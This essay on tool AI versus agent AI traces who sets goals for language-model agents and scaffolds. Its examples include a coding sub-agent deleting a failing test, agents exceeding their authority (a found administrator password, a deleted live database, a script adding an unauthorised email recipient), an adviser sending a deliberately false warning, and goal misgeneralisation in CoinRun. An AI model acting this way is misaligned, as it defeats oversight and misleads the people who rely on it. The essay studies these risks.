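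The robotaxi is an agent pursuing a goal it was given. The chatbot is a tool by Karnofsky's definition, since it only displays text, but the graduate got the goal from it. A tool can recommend a goal as easily as a way to reach one, so leaving the actions to people doesn't guarantee that they will choose the goals.

### Does a planner already have a goal?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute, argued that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, for example which information to gather. Karnofsky found this vague, since ordinary software searches for good answers all the time without having goals.

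Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) argued that a general planner would need a way to work out what the user wants, a model of the world, a method of finding good plans, and a way to explain them. Each of these can go wrong. No planner can check every possible plan, so it takes shortcuts, and the plan it returns depends on the shortcuts as well as on the goal. One standard route-finding method, for example, guarantees only that its route will take no longer than a known multiple of the fastest route's time. If that multiple is 1.2 and the fastest route takes 50 minutes, the driver may get one that takes an hour.

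However, a program can score plans without choosing the goal. The booking program scored flights using a value for the manager's time that somebody else had set. Yudkowsky's point is stronger when applied to the step that turns a user's few words into a score, because the program has to fill in much that the words leave open. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of an AI that is asked to "prevent human suffering" and comes up with two plans, one to kill all humans and the other to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Karnofsky's design has an advantage here, because a person reading the list would reject the first plan.

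That safeguard depends on the person being able to see what is wrong. Yudkowsky imagined a planner that recommends a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, though no human can verify how the protein will fold. Requiring explanations that people understand still leaves a problem, because the planner needs a standard for choosing among explanations. If the standard is how good the result will be, a false explanation can score well by leading the user to a good result. If the standard is accuracy, a harmful explanation can score well by causing what it predicts. Yudkowsky repeats a reader's example of a patient who asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The planner reports that death is near and unavoidable, and the patient despairs and ends their life, which makes the report accurate and removes the disease at no cost.

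*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) offers a partial answer. Optimising advice for its results favours manipulating the client's decision, but a designer can instead optimise for results assuming the client follows the advice. Suppose the adviser can recommend a Sunday flight, which gives the manager a 95% chance of arriving on time, or an early Monday flight, which gives an 80% chance. The manager dislikes losing a Sunday and would accept the Sunday flight only half the time, but would accept the Monday flight 90% of the time. For simplicity, assume that a manager who rejects the advice misses the opening.

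| Message | Chance of arriving if followed | Chance the manager accepts | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the Sunday flight | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
| Take the Monday flight | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Take the Sunday flight, with a false warning about Monday's | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |

An adviser that maximises the overall chance of arriving sends the false warning. One that maximises the chance of arriving if the manager follows the advice recommends the Sunday flight, and gains nothing by lying about the other flight. Karnofsky was therefore right that a planner need not be deceptive, but whether it is depends on what its designers reward. Separating the report from the action isn't enough to prevent deception. Drexler himself warned that competition may still favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing. A company that trained its adviser on how often customers took its recommendations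 would reward acceptance directly, much as a feed ranked by engagement rewards clicks.

### When the best plan is to build an agent

Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools want to become agents*, pointed out that a tool looking for the best plan should consider all the resources its controller has, including the tool itself. For almost any goal, the plan "turn me into an agent with that goal" could therefore score highest, and the smarter the tool, the better that plan would be. Even without proposing this explicitly, a complicated plan might turn the tool into an agent as a side effect, or lead people to consult it often and always do what it recommends.

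A commenter objected that a tool told to do one finite task and stop would do the task and stop. Armstrong answered that a tool could suggest a plan and stop, but the plan might still make the tool an agent. Another objection in the discussion was that Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when asked the way to Tunbridge Wells.

Each side is right about a different kind of tool. Google Maps ranks only routes, and no route includes connecting the software to a steering wheel. A planner that can consider anything its controller might do could rank plans that include such a step. Armstrong's word "want" is misleading, because his argument requires only that the tool rank such a plan first. A person must still accept the plan, unless the tool conceals what it will do, and concealment again raises the question of what the tool's designers reward.

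In Armstrong's scenario, the resulting agent would take over execution but keep the goal that the person gave the tool. The person would lose the pause between plan and action, when a manager who had asked for the cheapest possible trip might notice that the plan included a night in the airport and ask for something else.

### Have agents outcompeted tools?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern argued that tools would lose to agents for two reasons, one economic and one about learning. The economic argument starts from the time people take. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a process needs, and the machine's part becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

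1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

When *h* is one half, a machine ten times faster makes the process only 1.8 times faster, and even an infinitely fast machine would only double the speed of the process. The faster machines get, the more a firm gains by removing the person. A high-frequency trading firm that asked someone to approve each order would lose to one that didn't.

People may also stop contributing much to the result. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which human players use chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, people mostly picked among moves the program suggested. By about 2007, human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and eventually people mainly just prepared openings.

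The argument about learning is that a system that can act can also choose what to learn from. It can run the most informative experiment, look up a missing fact, or use more computation on a hard question. For example, a medical trial that can stop early once the answer is clear often needs far fewer patients than one of fixed size. Gwern adds that an agent can always imitate a tool by only communicating, so with enough data to learn when acting helps, it should do at least as well. But many of the "actions" Gwern lists, such as concentrating on one part of an image, take place inside the computation. They show that it helps to let a system make choices, which is a much weaker claim than that it helps to let the system control anything outside the computer.

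The forecast that economic pressure would favor agents over tools looks good in 2026, and Karnofsky's expectation that advanced AI would be a tool by default has fared worse. Gwern wrote that people don't want good directions from Google Maps but to reach their destination without driving, and millions of passengers have now ridden in robotaxis. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, observed that the leading AI companies were concentrating on agents able to plan and act across almost any task a person can do. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight as a significant driver of autonomy, although it says superhuman performance may not strictly require an agent.

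The forecast about learning is harder to judge. One reply to Gwern is that people will indeed build useful agents, but most of the agents' intelligence will come from training very large models to predict fixed data. On this view, GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, was an "intelligence forklift" that took 99.9% of the computation, with a light adapter on top to make it useful. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, so that figure is probably too high for current models. But today's agents usually contain a large predictor, and in that respect the reply has held up better than one would expect from treating tools and agents as strict alternatives.

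Neither argument implies that people will give up choosing goals. A trading firm can benefit from letting a program place orders without having any obvious reason to let it decide whether the firm should make money. Drexler similarly argues that competition provides little incentive to transfer strategic decisions to AI systems. The danger is that people will lose control over goals gradually, because an instruction such as "make money" leaves many choices open, and a program that acts a thousand times a second makes all of them without human input.

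### Separate services for separate tasks

Drexler proposes Comprehensive AI Services as an alternative to a single powerful agent. Many AI systems would each perform a bounded task, and developing new services is one of the services AI can provide. Together, the services could do anything a general AI could. Some might be agents, built as products for particular jobs. A language translation service, his example of a safe one, could become far better than any human translator without acquiring broader goals.

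Under this arrangement, the manager's trip might involve a translator, a flight finder, a payment system and a program that checks visas. Each receives a task, returns a result and stops. None of them needs information about why the manager is going to Lisbon, and a person can inspect what passes between them. Drexler argues that people add value by guiding such systems, rather than getting in the way, because the customer knows what the result is for.

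The usual objection is that a system of services may act like one agent even if no single service does. A company might connect a service that forecasts demand to others that design products, advertise them and reinvest the proceeds. Each performs a bounded task, but together they pursue profit indefinitely. If another service writes the task orders, no person selects even the subgoals, and the system is a version of Tallinn's master program.

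Drexler replies that a system made of rational agents need not maximise anything overall, and that its structure differs from that of a single agent. Many organisations fit this description, since their departments often work against one another. But this doesn't show that a particular set of services will avoid acting like an agent, and Drexler says the conditions for avoiding such behaviour need further study. As with the warehouse robot and its planner, someone has to examine the whole system as well as its parts, and in a market of services there may be no one responsible for doing that.

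### Training a predictor with no stake in the result

Tool AI and Drexler's services both limit what people ask AI to do, but neither rules out an AI having goals that nobody asked for. A model that learns to predict human writing can learn to imitate people who have goals. Gwern began to take this problem seriously after seeing how well GPT-3 could imitate an agent.

Bengio and colleagues therefore proposed a "Scientist AI" in 2025, which would explain the world instead of acting in it. One component would generate theories that could account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. The system could help scientists, check the actions that other AI systems propose, and assist research on safer AI.

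In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe how developers would train the central component, the Predictor. Its training data would distinguish facts, such as measurements and proofs, from records of what people said. If a manufacturer advertises that a battery lasts ten hours, the data would record that the manufacturer made this claim, and the Predictor would still have to estimate how long the battery actually lasts.

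The Predictor should then approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probability that a statement is true given a starting probability and the evidence. Suppose the ten-hour claim starts at 50%, and that the manufacturer would make it with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. The posterior is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 61%.

A model trained to imitate text learns to write such advertisements, while the Predictor should learn how much to believe them. Similarly, the Predictor uses a passage in which someone lies or begs for their life as evidence about the writer, and training doesn't reward it for continuing the passage.

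Developers would score the Predictor only on how closely its answers match this posterior for a fixed set of data. They would never reward it, or choose between versions of it, according to what happened after they released its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariant training and describe a Predictor trained this way as "disinterested". It can forecast that publishing a poll will change an election, but no version of it would score higher for changing one. A recommender trained for long-term engagement gets more reward when its early recommendations change what users want.

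This rule also applies to business decisions. A company that sold forecasts and dropped whichever version disappointed its customers would be running an outer loop like the one in Krueger and colleagues' tests, which brought back the incentive to influence the future. Most businesses would consider dropping that version quality control, so the rule may be harder to enforce in business decisions than in code.

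### How strong is the safety argument?

Even without a reward for causing harm, training might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues put a limit on that probability:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Among Predictors with random starting settings that make about the same amount of error, a certain share will be dangerous. *R* is the largest such share at any level of error, and *C* is the most that training can multiply the share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

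They expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a Predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 users over 100 critical replies each, the Predictor would have to misjudge 10,000 replies. If each mistake had a 1% chance and all were independent, the probability would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues say that the number is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. The example still makes the case look stronger than it is. Mistakes in a neural network often have a common cause, and a Predictor that misunderstood what emotional dependence looks like could misjudge all 10,000 replies. If that misunderstanding had a 1% chance of occurring, the disaster would too. Bengio and colleagues answer that misunderstandings that happen to lead to a particular harm should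 also be rare, and that training would penalise them for being inconsistent with other evidence. That is plausible for obvious errors, but less so for subtle ones that are also in the training data.

The argument also assumes that nobody has rigged the data or the starting probabilities to produce a harmful result, that the data are informative enough, and that the Predictor has enough computing power to approach the posterior and understand statements as people mean them. Even a perfect posterior must reflect the relevant dangers, and safety has to hold over the whole period of use, because many individually acceptable answers could add up to a harmful result. Neither *C* nor *R* can be calculated directly. Testers could refute a claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find them would not prove the claim.

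The work also provides requirements rather than a finished system, and it leaves the algorithm for labelling the data to be written. But it clearly explains what would have to be true for prediction to be safe, which Karnofsky's comparison with Google Maps did not do.

### Where does the goal go when the predictor gets a scaffold?

A Predictor can't book a flight by itself, so the design adds a scaffold, software that calls the Predictor and other programs and decides which outputs to release and which actions to take. In *AI Safety* (2026), the scaffold receives the assigned goal, develops a plan and proposes actions, such as installing a software patch, and the Predictor forecasts their consequences.

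The scaffold also uses the Predictor as a guardrail, to estimate how much each proposed answer or action would raise the chance of a specified harm, measured in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Suppose the harm is a hospital's computers failing, and the designers block anything that raises its log-odds by 0.5 or more. A patch that increases the chance of failure from 1% to 1.5% raises the log-odds by 0.41, so the scaffold allows it. A patch that increases the chance from 1% to 2% raises the log-odds by 0.70, so the scaffold blocks it.

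Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the complete system may be an agent even though the Predictor isn't. The scaffold may get its plans from another, untrusted AI model and rely on the guardrail to catch dangerous plans. Their theorem doesn't cover whether such agents are safe, and they leave that question to future work.

Several parties then share the selection of goals. People assign the goal and decide what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues call defining harm a very difficult normative question, and say that a definition able to withstand determined optimisation would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human aims. The scaffold, or whichever model it consults, fills in whatever the goal leaves open. If the manager asks for a pleasant evening and the untrusted model proposes a concert, the guardrail will allow it because a concert isn't dangerous. The guardrail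 can rule out some ends, but it can't check whether the manager would rather have stayed at home.

The scaffold could query the Predictor for the probability that the manager would enjoy each possible evening, then choose the evening with the highest probability. The Predictor would still have no goal for the evening, but the system as a whole would be maximising the manager's predicted enjoyment, and whoever wrote that query into the scaffold would have selected the system's goal.

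A forecast can also require a choice between outcomes. Imagine a public forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run. If the forecast is 5%, depositors stay calm and the true chance is 5%. If it is 90%, they rush to withdraw their money and the true chance becomes 90%. Either forecast would be accurate if published, so accuracy isn't enough to choose between them, and whoever does choose helps decide whether the bank survives.

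In this design, the Predictor estimates what would follow from each forecast, and the scaffold chooses one by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the less harmful result. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that this moves the multiplicity from the Predictor to the scaffold. It proposes reporting a set of answers, fixed by a deterministic rule that favours none of the outcomes. That avoids choosing for the depositors, but a newspaper would still have to decide which number to put in its headline.

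Anyone who can edit the scaffold can change the goal, just as an operator could edit the goal stack of the modular warehouse robot. This is better than having the goal hidden in a network's weights. But because the goal is in the scaffold, the Predictor's having no stake in outcomes protects people only from goals that might arise inside the Predictor. If the scaffold had a bad goal, the Predictor would still provide unbiased forecasts of how to achieve it, except where the designers had forbidden the harms involved.

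### Advice that people nearly always take

A system with no scaffold can still affect the world if people act on what it tells them. *From AGI to ASI* describes a question-answering program that interacts with a lasting world as an agent whose actions consist of text, though one with less control than most. This stretches the word "agent", since it might also cover a simple timetable lookup service. Still, the plan to keep people in charge by letting them approve everything has a weakness, because the system's answers can influence what they approve.

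Gwern argues that the more people use and trust a tool, the less they check its answers. Drivers who follow satellite navigation lose the skill to notice a bad route, and there were signs that work pressure was leading the people overseeing American military drones to approve decisions without properly checking them. Karnofsky also expected some human review to disappear, suggesting that developers could let a tool skip some of it once the tool's proposals for collecting data had proved reliable.

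A high acceptance rate doesn't by itself show that people have stopped choosing. Suppose two managers each receive 100 suggestions, five of them bad, and each accepts 95. One reads them carefully and rejects the five bad ones. The other barely looks and rejects five at random, so on average accepts 4.75 of the bad ones. Only the careful manager has much control, despite the identical acceptance rates. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to know which suggestions are bad, for example by planting some, and see who catches them. The result will also depend on whether people have time to check, whether they can judge the answer at all, and how much trouble it is to refuse. A nurse who must write a report each time she overrides the software has less of a choice than one who can click "no".

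How much control people give up by following advice also depends on what the advice is about. A driver who accepts every route from Google Maps still decides where to go. Thousands of drivers following the same advice can fill a quiet street or make everyone's journey slower, which nobody chose, but each driver still chose their own destination. A manager who accepts every suggestion for how to spend an evening, whom to hire and which markets to enter gives up much more control, even though the software is still a tool and the manager still approves each suggestion.

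## Who sets the goals in an agent built from a language model?

Tallinn's "master" program, which would turn a tool into an agent, was a thought experiment in 2011, but programmers released working versions in 2023. AutoGPT took a goal from the user, prompted the language model GPT-4 for a plan, and then prompted it again to carry out each step. BabyAGI kept a task list. After each task, it prompted a model to propose new tasks based on the result and to reorder the list. In both programs, the user supplied the overall goal and the model wrote the tasks.

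Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, considered systems like AutoGPT more agent-like than ChatGPT, but "extremely simplistic". He also argued that pursuing a user's goal is far from having goals as people do. A person's goals develop and shift over time. Someone who accepts a goal from outside, such as doing well in an exam, does so because it fits with the rest of their life, whereas AutoGPT had no other concerns for a goal to fit with.

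Goertzel also thought that language models couldn't pursue complex goals systematically, partly because they lacked the right kinds of memory. That view has dated quickly. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, mentions multi-agent systems that work on their own for hours.

### The parts of a scaffold

A language model produces text, and the scaffold, which many researchers call a harness, turns that text into actions. A typical coding agent works as follows:

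1. The scaffold puts together a text containing the operator's standing instructions, a list of tools, the user's request and any notes from earlier sessions. The operator is the person or company that set the agent up.
2. The model writes a next step, such as a command to search the code for "arrival time".
3. The scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the text.
4. The model receives the longer text and writes another step. This loop continues until the model writes a final answer or a question, or the scaffold reaches a limit.

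On longer jobs, the model also writes a task list and ticks off items. Its memory consists of files that remain after the session ends. *Learning from Every's Compound Engineering* describes programmers who have the agent summarise what it learned from each task in a kind of wiki, which it consults when planning later tasks.

A lead agent can also hand tasks to other agents, each with its own loop. It sets subgoals much as the upper policy does in hierarchical reinforcement learning, but each subgoal is a written message, which can be as vague as any other instruction. By autumn 2026, this kind of delegation was an ordinary commercial feature. Digital Matters' *Dynamic Workflows in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a service that runs many agents in phases. Houwing's *Can one agent start another?* (2026) considers a software "dark factory" in which a few people orchestrate agents that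 plan, write, review and deploy the code.

The modular warehouse robot kept its goal in a stack that an operator could edit. In a language-model agent, the goal is usually a passage in a long text that also contains file contents and the model's own notes. Deleting that passage doesn't necessarily stop the work. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced the task description with "xxxx" partway through recorded runs in simulated households, science labs and shops. Models could still produce further actions, sometimes after acknowledging that the task was missing, apparently using the record of earlier actions in place of a goal.

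### Tracing one request

Suppose a developer at a travel company asks a coding agent to stop the booking program from suggesting flights that land in the middle of the night. Goals can enter the agent's work from five places.

| Source | What it contributes | What the developer never chose |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training | A habit of adding tests to every change | To have new tests |
| The operator's standing instructions | Searches must take less than a second | To put speed ahead of a more thorough check |
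| The user's request | No suggestions of flights that land in the middle of the night | Nothing, but the words leave a lot open |
| Text the agent reads | An old support ticket that treats 11 p.m. to 5 a.m. as night | The hours that count as night |
| The agent's own plan | Remove the flights from the results and update the time-zone software | To hide the flights instead of ranking them lower, and to change software that other programs use |

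The agent searches the code, finds the old ticket and adopts its definition of night. It then removes every flight that lands during those hours. Customers see no flights on a route where the only flight lands at 2 a.m. Ranking night flights lower would have kept that flight visible. The lead agent then tells a second agent to make the tests pass. One test expects a 2 a.m. flight to appear in the results, so the second agent deletes the test.

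Updating the time-zone software is an ordinary means to the goal, even if it affects other programs. But the definition of night and the decision to hide flights are part of the goal itself, like the concert in Lisbon, so the new code could work as planned and still not be what the developer wanted.

People may also have trouble finding out later who made these choices. Brown (2026) observes in *The Handoff Problem* that decisions such as dropping a feature to meet a deadline often happen midway through an agent's session. Almost nobody updates the ticket that started the work, so the next person gets the code and a closed ticket, but no account of what was decided.

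### When should an agent ask?

The agent could have asked the developer what counts as night. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, sorts responses to vague requests into asking a question, stating an assumption and proceeding, and showing no sign of noticing that the request is vague. If the agent states its assumption, the user can at least correct it.

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an ideal agent asks when the expected value of the answer is greater than the burden of interrupting someone. If a question takes five minutes of the developer's time and a wrong guess wastes an hour, the agent should ask whenever the chance of guessing wrong is above 5/60, or one in twelve. If a wrong guess would destroy a database that takes 1,000 hours to rebuild, the agent should ask whenever that chance is above one in 12,000.

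Coding agents don't seem to weigh the possible damage in this way. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested five combinations of model and scaffold on 69 kinds of maintenance work, such as deleting old branches of a project. They worded each task in 32 ways, from fully explicit to very vague, and let the agents act without confirmation. The agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would be contained, and in 64.0% when it could spread through a shared or live system.

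When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 56% to 68% of runs, depending on the combination. The biggest factor was whether the instruction identified what to change. Agents that acted did the right thing and nothing more in 68% of runs when the instruction named the exact target, but in only 9% when it was vaguest about the target. These were simplified systems and mostly small models, so the rates don't predict how often companies will have accidents. Ji and colleagues do cite reports of a real accident, in which an agent working on a test system for the company PocketOS in 2026 deleted the live database and its backups.

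How often an agent asked the user depended on both its model and its scaffold. In the OpenCode scaffold, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 2%. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs in OpenAI's own scaffold but only 11% in OpenCode, perhaps because OpenAI's scaffold includes a ready-made action for asking the user. Whoever picks the scaffold therefore affects how many choices reach the user. According to *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026), people often design agents by intuition or chance, without searching through the alternatives.

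Agents asked questions more often as the target became less certain, since they could see several branches and ask which one the user meant. A vague purpose gave them less to ask about. With Claude Code and Haiku, the share of runs with a question rose to 63% as the purpose was worded less clearly, then fell to 50% at the vaguest level. This drop is unfortunate because agents have the most goal selection to do when the purpose is vaguest.

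### How much does asking help?

Pu and colleagues removed important details from tasks and gave agents a simulated user who could supply them. They counted a task as a success if at least one of three attempts worked.

| Model | Tool-use tasks: trials with a question | Tool-use tasks: success without and with a user | Coding tasks: trials with a question | Coding tasks: success without and with a user |
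|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% → 74% | 81% | 69% → 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% → 71% | 11% | 79% → 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% → 65% | 0% | 73% → 72% |

The gains on the tool-use tasks are large partly because half of those tasks were ones that agents had always failed without the missing details. GPT-5.2 gained the most overall but also asked many unnecessary questions.

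Pu and colleagues then changed one note in the instructions. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions in 300 trials. When they told it that the user was very busy and that it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124, and the improvement in its average score fell from 26 points to 17. An operator who adds the second note transfers choices from the user to the agent, whether or not the user knows about it.

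Asking helps much less with rules that the agent doesn't know exist. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models and four scaffolds on 48 tasks, sometimes leaving out the goal, the background information or the constraints. With full instructions, agents completed the task within the rules in 76.5% of runs. Without a stated goal, that rate fell to 12.5%. Without stated constraints, agents completed the task in 77.5% of runs but broke at least one rule in each of those runs.

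There is reason to judge an agent by rules that nobody gave it, because a user who forgets to mention a rule still has to live with the result. Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers to the agents' questions would have helped. They replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with the same system's average under full instructions. The estimated success rate rose to 36.6% when goals were missing, but only to 3.2% when constraints were missing, because agents rarely asked about missing constraints. The estimate assumes that every answer would supply everything missing, so real answers would probably help less.

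Developers can train agents to ask more questions. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6% of vague instructions in one test, and judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases, vague and clear. But according to *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, excess questions waste the user's effort and can add irrelevant information. Some questions are also hard for the user to answer. For example, a developer who has never thought about routes with only one flight may need to see the empty results page before deciding what to do about it.

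### Work that nobody requested

Some agents start without a request. An operator can have the scaffold wake the model at regular intervals to check whether anything needs doing, which is called a heartbeat. In its study, Anthropic found agents monitoring computer systems on heartbeats and others watching email for urgent business messages. On a scale from 1 to 10, Claude estimated the system monitoring at 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, and the email monitoring at 7.5 and 1.7. Anthropic treats these scores as rough comparisons. The operator chooses the purpose in advance, and the agent decides which events are worth acting on.

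Other software finds tasks in people's messages. *Finding the task is the easy half* (2026), by the software company this+that, gives an example: "Ridgeway declined our offer. Let's pursue Alderton." Many inbox tools would turn the second sentence into an item on a task list. If an agent then started work on that item, the sender would have supplied the agent's goal, perhaps without meaning to instruct any software.

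*GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that began work when its user had been away for more than 30 minutes. It received no task and chose among built-in routines for inspecting the system and improving itself. Its developers allowed it to write reports, create tools and do reversible maintenance, but not to publish anything, make payments or change the system destructively. The agent chose what to do from the kinds of work its developers had allowed, much like the warehouse robot that practised routes overnight.

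### Agents with no task at all

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, studied what agents do without a task or even built-in routines. The study gave six models a memory and a way to message a human operator. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and its output from one cycle became its input for the next.

Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven, the agents carried out projects, such as designing an algorithm based on how ants lay scent trails. In four, they experimented on themselves, for example by trying to predict their own next action. In the other seven, they wrote philosophy about their own nature. All six runs with OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three with Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy.

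This consistency suggests that much of the goal came from training, which is also Szeider's explanation. But Szeider also told the agents in the prompt that they were designed for continuous exploration and should choose proactively what to explore, so they resembled the agent that catalogued mosses after being told to choose its own goal. None of them asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after the session. This is mildly reassuring, though they had little opportunity to do harm with ten cycles and hardly any tools.

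In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) found much less initiative. They tested ten models, most of them small or older, on files from imaginary public services, such as a city's budget proposals or a hospital's staffing plans, with prompts like "Do what you want." The agents read the records in 97% of these open-ended runs, but wrote anything or set themselves a task in only 19%. Most kept rereading files until time or turns ran out. In about a third of runs, they stated that they needed an instruction.

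The difference probably has several causes. The two studies used different models and counted different things as activity, and Szeider's prompt pushed the agents harder to find something to do. Kozachek and Srivastava's models did about as little in an empty workspace, so a lack of material doesn't explain their agents' inactivity.

A more realistic instruction, "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing," hardly changed the results, and most models still left the pending decisions alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5, added to the test for this prompt, worked on a pending decision in 87% of its runs, but in 35% it also wrote a file that contradicted the records. For a hospital or city council, an agent that does the work but invents a figure may be worse than one that does nothing.

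### How people supervise agents

Anthropic studied how much freedom people give agents in ordinary work, which experiments with vague or missing tasks can't show. It used millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, including sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The study timed each turn from when Claude started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, then shortened somewhat as the number of users doubled. Anthropic later reported that average use of Claude Code was 20 hours a week.

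New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users replace step-by-step approval with active monitoring. That is plausible, but they may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

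The reasons for stopping show that people often specify their goals during the work. When Claude stopped by itself, it was offering the user a choice between approaches 35% of the time and clarifying a vague request 13% of the time. When users interrupted, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Claude asked questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

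Less of this supervision is visible among other companies' agents that use Claude. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, where agents usually have more to decide. Both figures are upper bounds, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. But only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible. Almost half of all actions were in software engineering, where people can test the results more easily than in law or medicine.

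### Fresh authority for a changed task

Suppose the agent fixing the booking program can't open the test database, finds an administrator's password in an old file and considers using it. It still has the developer's goal, but the developer never authorised that way of reaching it. *When One Task Becomes Another* (Soto, 2026) proposes, in response to such workarounds, that an agent should need fresh authority whenever its task changes materially, and that the surrounding system should decide whether to grant it. An agent trying to finish a job is badly placed to judge whether finishing it justifies a new action.

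Soto also distinguishes failures of task lineage from failures of scope identification, and argues that they need different controls. As the names suggest, lineage concerns how the current task derives from the one a person authorised, while scope concerns what that person's authorisation covers. An agent could know which request it was working on and still be wrong about whether the request covered an administrator's password.

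Zava (2026), in *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks*, similarly argues that an agent may lose its task or the reason for its permissions when the scaffold clears or summarises its text to save space. The scaffold should therefore reload both before allowing the agent to use another tool. Zava cites an October 2026 OpenAI report on an agent that took up an unrelated, malicious email task after such a reset. The agent wrote scripts to add an unauthorised recipient to a message but never ran them. Companies have begun to sell similar controls. Anthony (2026), in *1Password limits AI agent access with task-based verification*, reports that the password-management company 1Password ties an agent's access to checks on each task and keeps passwords outside the model.

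Deciding which changes are material is difficult. If the agent decides, its own judgement is again the safeguard. If every new step counts, people will face constant requests for approval, and Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users already approve 93% of such requests. Anthropic advises against requiring approval for every action. A more practical rule would require fresh authority for certain kinds of action, such as using a new password, changing another team's software or spending money.

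Such a rule would stop the agent from using the administrator's password, but not from hiding every night flight, because the agent already has the permissions it needs to do that. For choices like that, the agent still needs to ask good questions or state its assumptions.

### Who can change the agent's goal?

The developer supplied the booking program's goal. The agent decided most of what its goal left open, influenced by its training, the operator's instructions and an old ticket. An agent on a heartbeat gets its purpose from the operator, and one with no task relies largely on its prompt and training. In each case, the person affected by the agent's choices may have had no part in setting the goal, as with a patient whose hospital lets an agent draft the staffing plan.

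The developer can interrupt at any time to change the request, and the operator can rewrite the standing instructions. Neither can edit the habits the model learned in training, though both can add instructions that may override them. A correction also has to reach every agent doing the work. If the developer tells the lead agent to rank night flights lower instead of hiding them, the second agent may still be deleting tests based on the old request.

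## Do AI agents keep to the goals they are given?

When we call a system an executor of other people's goals, we assume that it pursues the goal it was given. That assumption is safe for the warehouse robot's planner, which searches for a way to reach whatever goal it receives. It is less safe for a system that learned its behaviour from rewards, because training makes rewarded behaviour more common, and the same behaviour may fit several goals.

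The AI researcher Richard Ngo asked what it means to "give" an AI a goal. Suppose developers reward an AI each time it solves a maths problem, and during training it can only think about the problems and cannot acquire more computers. The AI might then aim to find the answers by any means, including acquiring more computers, or it might aim only to work them out by thinking. Both goals would have earned the same rewards, so the training record can't be used to tell which one the AI has. Ngo found the narrower goal more natural for a task like this. Someone who wants a coffee could order ten to make sure that one arrives, but people don't usually think about coffee that way.

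The developers meant to build one of the two AIs and may have built the other, even if, as one could object, both have the same goal and differ only in how ambitiously they plan.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one route. The agent received a reward for collecting the coin, which was always at the right end of the level during training. It learned to play well, even on levels it had not seen.

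The researchers then moved the coin. The agent still cleared the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the right-hand end.

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the one its developers intended. In 1,000 training levels with the coin at the right-hand end, an agent that aims for the coin and an agent that aims for the end would both collect 1,000 coins. If the coin were somewhere else in 100 of those levels, the second agent would miss most of those 100 coins, and training would favour the first. Developers can therefore separate the two goals by varying the training levels, but only if they realise that the agent could learn either one.

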